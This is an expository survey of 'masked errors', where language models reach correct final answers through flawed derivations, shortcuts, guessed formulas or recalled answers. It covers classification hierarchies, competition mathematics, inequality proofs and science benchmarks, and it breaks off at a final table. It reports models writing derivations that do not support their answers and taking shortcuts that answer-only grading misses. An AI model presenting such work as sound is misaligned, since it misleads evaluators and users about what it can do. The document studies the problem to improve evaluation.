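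With only two levels, the published accuracies are enough to calculate both masked-error rates. Park's team trained separate networks for the coarse and fine labels on the BREEDS subset of living things. They also trained H-CAST, a single network that learns both levels together and has to base its predictions for both on related regions of the picture.

| | Two separate networks | H-CAST |
|---|---|---|
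| Both labels correct | 66% | 85% |
| Correct coarse labels with a wrong fine label | 13% | 6% |
| Correct fine labels with a wrong coarse label | 8% | 0.1% |

When H-CAST gets the fine label right, its coarse label almost never contradicts it. It still sometimes gets the coarse label right and the fine label wrong, as one would expect from a consistent but imperfect system. For example, it can correctly label an animal as a bear but choose the wrong kind of bear.

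Mistakes that begin low in the hierarchy are usually less serious than ones that begin higher up. Liu and Zhuang therefore looked at the depth of the first wrong branch as well as the number of errors. Their aircraft labels have three levels: manufacturer, family and variant. When their classifier got the variant wrong, it still had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier that ignores the hierarchy. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on variants.

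A score based on the manufacturer would count all of these near misses as correct. Liu and Zhuang's classifier gets about 55% of variants right, so near misses make up roughly another 21% of the photos, and about 27% of its correct manufacturers would come with a wrong variant. For the ordinary classifier, the figure is about 25%. The better classifier has the higher masked-error rate here because more of its mistakes still get the manufacturer right.

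Whether a near miss matters depends on who uses the label. Liu and Zhuang also worked with photos of skin lesions, using a hierarchy with 40 specific diagnoses. Leaf accuracy counts confusing two kinds of mole the same as calling a melanoma benign, although only the melanoma mistake could be fatal. For a first screening, the coarse label may be all a doctor needs.

In the skin data, 70% to 74% of the wrong diagnoses had already gone wrong at the top of the hierarchy, in a single decision among four broad groups. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to that decision, accuracy on the specific diagnosis rose from about 57% to about 79%. Scoring only the broad group would therefore catch most of the wrong diagnoses but mark more than a quarter of them as correct.

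Hierarchies of text labels have the same problem, and the top level can be easy to guess. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had language models classify logical fallacies in three rounds. A model first decides whether a fallacy is formal (a flaw in the argument's structure) or informal, then picks a subcategory, and finally names one of 232 specific fallacies. Random guessing would be right half the time in the first round.

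The models in that study often confused two informal fallacies, quoting someone out of context and changing a sentence's meaning by stressing a particular word. A score for the first round would not show this confusion. The models could also revise earlier choices in later rounds, so an evaluator scoring the path must decide whether a wrong first choice still counts as an error after the model corrects it.

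### When rules determine the path

In the photo tests, a model can recognise a fish without ever thinking about vertebrates. Customs codes work differently, because the path is how an official arrives at the answer. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, use the example of a plug-in hybrid SUV with a 2.5-litre petrol engine. Three codes look plausible:

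- 8703.23 covers cars with only a petrol engine. The electric motor rules it out.
- 8703.40 covers hybrids that can't charge from an external source. This car charges from a wall outlet, so that code is wrong too.
- 8703.60 covers hybrids that can charge externally, and is correct.

All three codes begin with 8703, so scoring only the first four digits would count any of them as correct. An importer who used the wrong code would still face the legal consequences.

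Wang and colleagues built a system that works down the tariff one level at a time. At each level, a language model (DeepSeek V3.2) chooses only from the categories inside its previous choice, using the relevant notes and exclusions. They tested the system on 370 simple cases and 370 hard ones. In the hard cases, similar products have different codes because of details such as the thickness of a steel plate.

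| Level-wise accuracy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (final code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 97.0% | 95.3% | 90.4% |
| Hard cases | 84.8% | 73.0% | 58.3% |

Because the system can only move from a category to one inside it, it cannot correct a wrong choice later. The drop in accuracy from one level to the next therefore shows how many cases first failed at that level. Of every 100 hard cases, about 15 fail at the first level, 12 at the second and 15 at the third. More than a third of the failures happen at the first level, which cannot be seen from the final accuracy of 58.3% alone. Better rules for fine distinctions would not prevent these failures, because they would apply only after the first choice.

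This design also rules out System A's mistake, because a correct final code can't have a wrong ancestor. The masked-error rate on this measure is therefore zero. But the system could still choose a correct branch for a bad reason. For example, it might pick 8703.60 because it assumes that every hybrid charges from a wall outlet. That assumption gives the right code for this SUV but the wrong one for an ordinary hybrid, and level-wise accuracy would not reveal the false assumption. Wang's team checked some predictions for missed exclusions and wrong threshold comparisons, but they did not turn those findings into a score.

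## Mathematics: right final answer, faulty derivation

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer but no fixed way to reach it, unlike a customs tariff, which has a correct choice at every level. Two sound solutions may not share a single line, so evaluators tend to compare only the final answers.

A program first finds the final answer in the model's text, which is easy if the model was instructed to put it in a box. It then standardises the format and compares the result with the answer key. An exact text match fails some correct answers, such as 1 − √2 when the key has −√2 + 1. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common fix, in which a language model checks whether the two forms are equivalent.

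This kind of matching can be very accurate. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) reports that its automatic answer judge agreed with every human label on a development set.

### A wrong method that gives the right answer

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* includes a solution to the following problem. A point goes through six rounds. In each round, it is reflected in the x-axis, moved up 2 units, and then reflected in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1). Where did it start?

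To undo one round, a solver has to reverse all three moves, starting with the last. The model reversed the moves correctly but counted each one as a whole round.

| Reversed move | Result | Where the model thought it was | Where it actually was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect in the y-axis | (7, −1) | After round 5 | Partway through round 6 |
| Move down 2 | (7, −3) | After round 4 | Partway through round 6 |
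| Reflect in the x-axis | (7, 3) | After round 3 | After round 5 |
| Reflect in the y-axis | (−7, 3) | After round 2 | Partway through round 5 |
| Move down 2 | (−7, 1) | After round 1 | Partway through round 5 |
| Reflect in the x-axis | (−7, −1) | Start | After round 4 |

So the model undid two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and a second sends it back, so the point is in the same place after round 4 as at the start. Nothing in the model's response indicates that it took this into account. If the problem had specified five rounds, the same counting would have given (−7, 1), and the correct answer would have been (7, 3).

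Another model, which the researchers had trained differently, used the fact that two rounds cancel out to solve the problem correctly. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end. A strict grader would count both solutions as masked errors, although only the first model's method was wrong.

### What kinds of error get through

Wang and colleagues sorted such solutions into four types: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors.

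Their example of a jump is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's response to a competition problem about pairs of subsets. The model wrote seven steps with headings about deriving and simplifying a formula, but it never derived or simplified anything before giving the correct answer, 245.

The conceptual error involves the "superfactorial" of 4, which is a tower of powers containing twenty-four 24s. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got the definition wrong and used a much shorter tower. The problem required only the last digit, which is 6 for both towers because 24 raised to any positive even power ends in 6.

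Their example of a logical error is harder to judge. The problem asks for the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The model assumed that the quadratic equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. It checked that this quadratic stays within the limits, then declared that 17 was the maximum.

The check proves that 17 is possible, but it doesn't rule out a larger total. The missing argument is short. Let p, q and r be the values of the quadratic at 0, ½ and 1. Then:

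- a = 2p − 4q + 2r
- b = −3p + 4q − r
- c = p

p, q and r all lie between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are each at most 8, |c| is at most 1, and the total is at most 17.

All of the model's calculations were correct, and the case it assumed happened to be the best one, so this is a masked error only if the grader expects a proof.

Wang's team allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. Their example of a calculation error, the miscalculated cube-root sum, did not affect the answer because the problem needed only the sum's whole-number part.

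The Miracle Steps paper divides the errors more finely, into six types. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers, then collected four responses to each of 170 competition-style questions. Annotators classified the flawed solutions that had correct answers.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero (it isn't) | 34 |
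| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets the sign of x wrong when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

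These errors vary a lot in seriousness. In the largest group, the solution relies on an unstated condition that turns out to hold, which many teachers would barely mark down. Miracle steps are much worse, because the written work gives no reason to believe the answer.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, the researchers required the model to answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them in 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of error. On an AIME problem, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6% of the time.

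The researchers think the model probably memorised some of the answers during pretraining, which would explain how it could reach a correct value after its derivation failed. They say the evidence is only correlational. A model can have a good sense of the likely answer without having seen the problem before, and having the answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than knowing it.

### Harder problems have more masked errors

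The best-known rates come from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which collected solutions by twelve openly available Qwen and Llama models to problems from four test sets. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, whether a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers reviewed | Containing an error | Masked-error rate |
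|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competitions | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng's team built the dataset to test automatic checkers and deliberately included equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. This balance doesn't distort the table's rates of masked errors, which use only the solutions with correct answers. It would distort an error rate for all solutions. For example, 76% of the Omni-MATH solutions in the dataset contain an error, but half of the solutions were included because their final answers were wrong.

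The researchers also spread the sample across models to keep the strongest and weakest from dominating it. In an ordinary test, strong models would contribute more of the correct answers. This difference probably matters little here, because no model had a notably higher rate than the others. The rate rose with difficulty for all of them.

Discarded solutions are a bigger problem. Three experts reviewed each solution, and the team added up to two more if the first three disagreed. The team dropped about 30% of solutions because no three experts gave the same verdict. If the same share of correct answers was dropped from Omni-MATH, the true rate of flawed solutions among correct answers could be anywhere from 36% (if all the dropped solutions were sound) to 66% (if all of them were flawed).

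The higher part of that range is more likely. Experts had to agree on where the first error was, so the team could drop a solution even if all five considered it flawed. Experts also agreed less often on flawed solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions kept in the dataset, the first three experts agreed on 80% of those without errors but only 48% of those with errors.

The figures are therefore reasonable rough estimates for those twelve models under a fairly strict definition of an error, but they don't describe current models, which are far stronger.

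Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct 256 times on each problem, used a reward model to choose one attempt, and had people check it. The masked-error rate rose with difficulty across MATH, AIME and Omni-MATH.

Larger models did not always do better. On AIME, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a higher masked-error rate than a math-specialized model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Wang's team attributes this mainly to jumps in the Llama model's reasoning and to logical errors.

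Allowing more attempts didn't close the gap between the automatic score and the human-checked score either. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives an idea of how large the gap can get under pass@N. With 1,024 attempts per problem, its small answer-trained model solved about 58% of AIME 2024 when only the answer counted, but 27% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the derivation. Gemini was stricter than human annotators, so 27% is probably too low.

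### Finding a bound without proving it

Inequality problems have some of the highest rates of masked errors, because a solver can often find the answer without proving anything. Suppose the task is to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, which suggests the correct answer, 2. But a single case can't show that the inequality holds for every a and b with C = 2. Proving that takes another step, such as expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0.

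Sheng and colleagues built the IneqMath benchmark from 200 new problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 96 problems the model has to find a constant, and in 104 it has to choose the correct relation between two expressions from six options. They prompted the models to give rigorous and logically sound steps.

Four language-model judges each checked for a different fault: generalising from a few examples, leaving a logical gap, using an unjustified approximation, or miscalculating. A solution counted as fully correct only if its answer was right and it passed all four judges. The last column of this table is calculated from the two before it.

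| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps | Masked-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Average of all models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 88% |

By answers alone, Grok 3 mini beats o3 by a wide margin. With the steps included, o3 is far ahead.

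On average, the derivation was faulty for 90% of the correct constants and 86% of the correct relations. Only the relation problems were multiple choice, so guessing among the options doesn't explain the high rates.

Most of the faults were missing arguments. Averaged over all models, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% generalised from examples, but only 7% contained a miscalculation. Even if all the solutions with miscalculations had correct answers, they would make up at most 16% of the correct answers. Counting only miscalculations would therefore give a rate far below 88%.

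The judges also made mistakes. On the development set, the judge that checked calculations matched human labels only 71% of the time, while the other three did so at least 91% of the time.

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro also need some caution. Sheng's team limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and both Gemini and o3 improved with a higher limit. Gemini's 14% rate comes from two flawed solutions among 14 correct answers, and the problems it solved within the limit may have been easier than average. A higher limit didn't help o1, though, whose share of fully correct solutions stayed at 8% when the limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens.

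### Why one study found almost no masked errors

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that mismatches are very rare in mathematics, which seems to contradict these findings. Its test set, MATH-500, is drawn from MATH, where Zheng's team found errors in 18.8% of solutions with correct final answers.

Difficulty can't explain much of this conflict, because both studies used problems from the same collection. It does have a large effect in general, as the rate in Zheng's data was about 15 times higher on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K.

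The checker's strictness is a better explanation. In the Reward Modeling study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. The Miracle Steps study used the same model, but told it to look for errors, logical flaws and imprecise points, and gave it detailed descriptions of the study's six types. These descriptions included omissions as small as not stating that a denominator isn't zero.

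People also checked the same solutions, which came from two versions of Qwen3-4B. These are the masked-error rates calculated from their counts.

| Problem set | Correct answers | Human annotators | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

On the MATH problems, Gemini flagged every solution that the annotators had flagged, plus 50 that they considered sound, which doubled the share of solutions flagged. The choice of checker made much less difference on the harder sets, where people also found many errors.

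With Gemini as the grader, the masked-error rate was 30% in one study and almost zero in another, on problems from the same source. The studies gave Gemini different instructions, but they also used different models to write the solutions. The models tested in the Reward Modeling paper include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are both much stronger than Qwen3-4B.

Another experiment in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* suggests stronger models make fewer masked errors. The researchers chose 32 questions on which their small model had sometimes reached the correct answer, but never through a sound derivation. They gave these to four leading models of 2025, and people checked the results.

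| Model | Correct answers | Flawed derivations | Masked-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

One question asked how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found a pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and declared that there was only one. That is true, but the failed attempts don't prove it. (Applying the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only at a = ½ and b = 1.)

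These rates are weak evidence of how often the four models make masked errors on ordinary problems, because the researchers picked questions likely to produce such errors. The comparison between models is more useful, though each model answered every question only once. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions hard to assess because they were so brief, which may have raised its rate.

Differences in model strength and in how strictly solutions were checked could together explain most of the conflict. How much each contributes is unclear, because Reward Modeling didn't run a strict check on its own MATH-500 solutions. Its result is good evidence that derivations on MATH rarely conflict with a reference solution, but weaker evidence that the derivations are rigorous.

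Their explanation, that there are many possible solutions, is less convincing. OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions, yet more than half of the small model's correct answers there came from flawed derivations.

### What has changed since

Newer models have surpassed all those that produced these rates. Zheng's and Wang's figures come from openly available models released in 2024 or earlier, and the figures for IneqMath and the 32 selected questions come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

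Progress since then has been fast. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tests models on 100 research-level mathematics questions. Claude Opus 4.7 made 20 attempts at each question and solved 44 of them at least once. By September 2026, the top score had reached 91. The benchmark scores only final answers, so these results don't show how many derivations were sound.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between answers and reasoning is closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that it shrinks for the best and largest models, and attributes this to their relying less on superficial patterns. A 2024 study that the paper discusses had found that the gap grew as models got larger. The newer result fits the IneqMath figures for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't provide a current masked-error rate for problems like those in MATH or Omni-MATH.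 Ren and colleagues examined how recent frontier models reached their answers, but on science benchmarks.

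## Hard science questions: shortcuts, harmless slips and broken arguments

Two studies from August 2026 used questions from Humanity's Last Exam to test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard science. Yeadon and colleagues found a broken argument behind 1.3% of the three models' correct answers. Ren and colleagues found that 8% to 21% of the same models' correct answers came from shortcuts. Part of the gap is because Ren's team also included mathematics and chemistry. The teams also differed greatly in what they counted as a fault.

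### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues ask three questions about a solution:

1. Does the suspected shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
2. Does it bypass the tested ability? A valid method that differs from the reference solution is fine.
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

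The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a metal salt. It used the data to derive an equation linking the masses of the metal and the rest of the salt. It then tried iron, checked all the conditions, and used the equation to rule out other candidates. Ren's team accept this solution.

Another problem involved an unknown thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. The answer was correct, because thallium carbonate (87% metal) and thallium nitrate (77%) don't fit. But the model never calculated either figure, so the team count this as a shortcut.

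Their main example from mathematics gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must be close to it. It checked which odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 were prime, then multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. Ren's team call this a shortcut because a numerical search replaced the number theory the problem was meant to test.

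Models can also recall the answer. One physics question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope that would have zero length if nothing stretched it. The model got stuck on the forces, wrote that it remembered the shape was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the model skipped the derivation that the question was designed to test.

### How often models take shortcuts

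Ren's team collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad-level problems and Humanity's Last Exam questions, plus 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. A panel of AI judges, whose verdicts matched experts' about 75% of the time, checked all the solutions for shortcuts, including those with wrong answers.

| | Easy | Olympiad level | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
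| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| All subjects | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| All subjects, strongest version of each model family | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

The "all subjects" row exaggerates the effect of difficulty because only strong models answered the easy problems. The last row is a fairer comparison and still shows a large increase.

Models got 89.1% of the easy problems right. Shortcuts made up at most 2.5% of those correct answers, assuming every shortcut led to a correct answer. On the two harder sets combined, the share was much higher for every model. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three.

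| Model | Correct answers | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among correct answers | Shortcuts that reached a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43% |
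| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 7% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the share of correct answers based on shortcuts grows steeply as models get weaker. That conclusion depends heavily on the two weakest models. Among the other nine, GPT-5.2 answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5, but about the same share of its correct answers were based on shortcuts.

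This is because two effects offset each other. Weaker models took more shortcuts, but these usually led to wrong answers, while stronger models took fewer and nearly half of theirs led to correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7's solutions were about as likely to be correct with a shortcut (43%) as without one (42%).

Gemini's low figure needs some caution. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and no model judged its own work. A solution from one of these three counted as a shortcut only if both remaining judges agreed, while for other models two votes out of three were enough. This probably makes the three look somewhat better than they would if two of three judges had decided their cases too.

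### Newer versions usually take fewer shortcuts

To compare versions fairly, the researchers gave successive models in three families the same 289 questions and used one outside judge for each family.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Shortcuts among all solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

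The judges differ in strictness, so shortcut rates aren't comparable between families. Within each family, the rate fell with every new version except Claude Opus 4.8, which took more shortcuts than 4.7 and also answered fewer questions correctly. This reversal appeared with every judge the team tried.

The reversal had little effect on masked shortcuts. On the main set of questions, the share of solutions with a shortcut rose from 20.9% for Opus 4.7 to 38.2% for Opus 4.8. But most of Opus 4.8's shortcuts led to wrong answers, which already lower an outcome score. Among correct answers, the share rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

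### Which answers invite shortcuts

Shortcut rates ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren's team suspect that the answer format explains PHYBench's low rate. The subject could also explain it, since physics had fewer shortcuts than mathematics or chemistry at every difficulty level above easy.

The kinds of shortcut also differed by subject. Numerical searches, enumeration and extrapolated patterns made up 25% of the shortcuts in mathematics, but 4% in physics and 6% in chemistry. In physics, 66% were guessed formulas, which models often recalled from memory. In chemistry, 60% were guessed answers, such as the thallium salt. Asking for a formula may therefore prevent a search, but a model can still recall the formula from memory.

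### Is a search wrong if it finds the right answer?

The main argument against shortcuts is that people use benchmark scores to predict what a model can do elsewhere. A model that solves quadratic equations by trying whole numbers will fail when the roots are not whole numbers, while one that uses the quadratic formula won't. If both models get the same score, it can't predict which one will solve the next equation. Ren's team also found that when models were told not to use shortcuts, they mostly gave up instead of finding a derivation, which suggests that many of the shortcuts were used because the models couldn't derive the answer.

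The research group Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to review traces from o3-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, and they had a similar concern. The traces covered 29 attempts at problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. In one attempt, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. If the conjecture had been false, nothing in the model's work would have revealed that. Epoch AI calls this kind of shortcut "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the 13 correct attempts.

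However, a search can prove its answer, as the six-primes solution does. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so once the model has found six primes with the right product, no other set of primes is possible. Ren's team say that the solution fails all three of their tests, but it seems to pass the third, because this check is conclusive. Taking the sixth root was also sensible because the primes were consecutive.

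Experts work this way too. A physicist may guess the form of a solution, substitute it into the equation, and rely on a theorem that the solution is unique. Ren's rules allow this when the method is accepted and the check is conclusive. But then a judge has to decide what the question was "meant" to test, and the question may not make that clear. The study's standard prompt called for a step-by-step solution with full reasoning but didn't forbid searching.

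Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the claim that the answer is right from the claim that the model can derive it. A conclusive search is good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second. An inconclusive guess, like the thallium salt, is weak evidence for both. Someone who only needs the six primes has no reason to object to the search, but someone measuring skill in number theory does.

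The defence of searching doesn't apply to most of the shortcuts the study counted. Only about 11% of the 682 shortcuts that the researchers sorted by subject and type were numerical searches or enumerations, so removing those searches and enumerations would lower the shortcut rates by roughly a tenth. Most of the rest were guessed formulas or answers, although some of those may also have been checked conclusively.

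### Most false statements in physics solutions were harmless

Of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false statement. Yeadon's team sorted these 24 by the role the error played.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Share of correct answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored and dropped, or repaired | 8 | 5.2% | States that a matrix has rank 1, then correctly calculates its rank as *d* |
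| Side claim | 7 | 4.5% | Misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| Slip that the answer survives | 7 | 4.5% | Includes a stray factor of +1 or −1 twice, so it cancels |
| Broken argument | 2 | 1.3% | Gives a reason about the wrong quantity |

One of the two broken arguments was about a violin. The AI model had to identify which group of parameters in a model of the instrument would change when a mute was clipped to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in that group, a resonance frequency, would go up or down. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that a different parameter, an amplitude, gets smaller. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

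The team had excluded multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing, but part of this question was still a choice between two options, so an argument about the wrong quantity had a good chance of giving the right direction.

The other broken argument could also be described as a harmless slip, which shows how hard it is to separate the two. The question asked how many values in a physical system's spectrum were below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still right because both are below 14.

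The stray factor poses the opposite problem. It was used in calculating the final expression, so the answer did depend on a false formula, even though the mistake cancelled. A strict grader could count all seven such slips as load-bearing errors, which would make the rate 9 out of 154, or 5.8%.

The 1.3% is also imprecise because it rests on two cases. Even if the solutions were independent and randomly sampled, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 5%. The labels also required judgement, and the authors had to settle 16 of the 24 themselves.

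Yeadon's rules don't penalise a missing argument, so the solution that recalled the rope's shape could pass Yeadon's test but fail Ren's. The solution that misstated a matrix's rank and later corrected it would probably pass Ren's test, though it fails Yeadon's.

Ren's team measured how much the two ideas differ. They gave an AI checker 226 solutions with correct answers and asked it to look for wrong steps, ignoring strategy. It flagged 53% of the solutions without a shortcut and 85% of those with one. By this checker's standard, more than half of solutions with correct answers would contain an error, whatever the share of shortcuts. That is far above the 15.6% in Yeadon's physics data, where people reviewed most of the solutions.

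For physics alone, Ren and colleagues report that shortcuts made up 5.2% of the correct answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So for similar models in the same subject, the rate is about 16% when counting any false statement, 5% when counting shortcuts, and 1% when counting only false statements that break the argument. The question sets differ, but the definitions alone could explain most of this spread.

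### Most errors in long reasoning never reach the answer

Yeadon's team asked for finished solutions in numbered steps. Reasoning models also produce much longer working, in which they try ideas, identify mistakes and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace which parts of this working lead to the answer.

They split a trace into short steps, usually a sentence each, and link each step to the earlier ones it relates to. Labels on the links distinguish a premise from a correction, a change of plan and so on. Suppose a model is calculating the volume of a box with a square base:

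1. The base has sides of 6 cm.
2. So its area is 30 cm².
3. Wait, 6 × 6 is 36, so the area is 36 cm².
4. The height is 10 cm, so the volume is 360 cm³.

The answer in line 4 uses line 3, which uses line 1. Line 3 also links to line 2, but the label marks that link as a correction, so the error in line 2 never reaches the answer.

Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand to develop the scheme, and AI models then labelled 1,260 more. Another AI model looked for errors in the traces for AIME problems and for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For three older reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), Lee's team report that 79.6% of the errors never reached an answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

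They also report that 32.8% of the errors that did reach an answer led to a correct one, whereas the other figures give 29.4% (6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 14.4)). The two differ because the researchers calculated each percentage separately for the six combinations of model and test set and then averaged the results, and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of two averages. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives slightly different results.

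| | Average of six combinations | All errors pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached an answer | 79.6% | 82.8% |
| Led to a correct answer | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Led to a wrong answer | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| Correct share of those that reached an answer | 32.8% | 34.9% |

The finding that about four in five errors go unused is fairly robust. The researchers read 30 errors labelled unused and agreed that 27 were, mostly because the model had changed its approach or corrected itself. When they relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with a different AI model, the unused share hardly changed (89.7% instead of 89.3%).

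The split among the remaining errors is much less reliable. In the same test, the share of connected errors that led to a correct answer rose from about 35% to 89%. Some of the flagged errors are also doubtful. In a sample of 153, people judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% to be somewhat wrong, and 20% not to be errors.

These percentages are shares of errors, not of correct answers, so none of them is a masked-error rate. The three reasoning models averaged about 13 errors per trace on GPQA, so a rule against any false statement would probably fail most of their traces, including many whose final argument was sound.

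Epoch AI's review of o3-mini-high supports the same conclusion. The mathematicians found hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas, in about 75% of the 29 traces. Only 16 traces had wrong answers, so at least five or six of the 13 with correct answers must have contained a hallucination. The masked-error rate is therefore roughly 45% or more if any false statement counts as an error.

Errors had more influence in a model that didn't produce long reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left only 34% of its errors on AIME and 39% on GPQA unused. Of the errors that the model used to reach an answer, 5% on AIME and 38% on GPQA led to a correct one. Lee's team attribute high rates on GPQA to its multiple-choice format, which gives a model a fair chance of choosing the right option after a mistake.

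The links describe how the text fits together, which may differ from how the model computed its answer. Lee and colleagues compared them with a test that hides one step from the model and measures how much this changes its predictions for a later step. The test was little better at predicting the links than choosing the nearest earlier steps. An error that looks unused in the text could still have influenced the answer.

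### Which standard to use

These results suggest three standards, each based on a more serious fault than the last. The mildest fault is any false statement, even one the model later corrects. An error that the answer depends on is worse, though correcting it may be enough to repair the argument. The most serious fault is the lack of a valid argument, whether the model gives a broken one or none.

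| Fault | Measured share of correct answers | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
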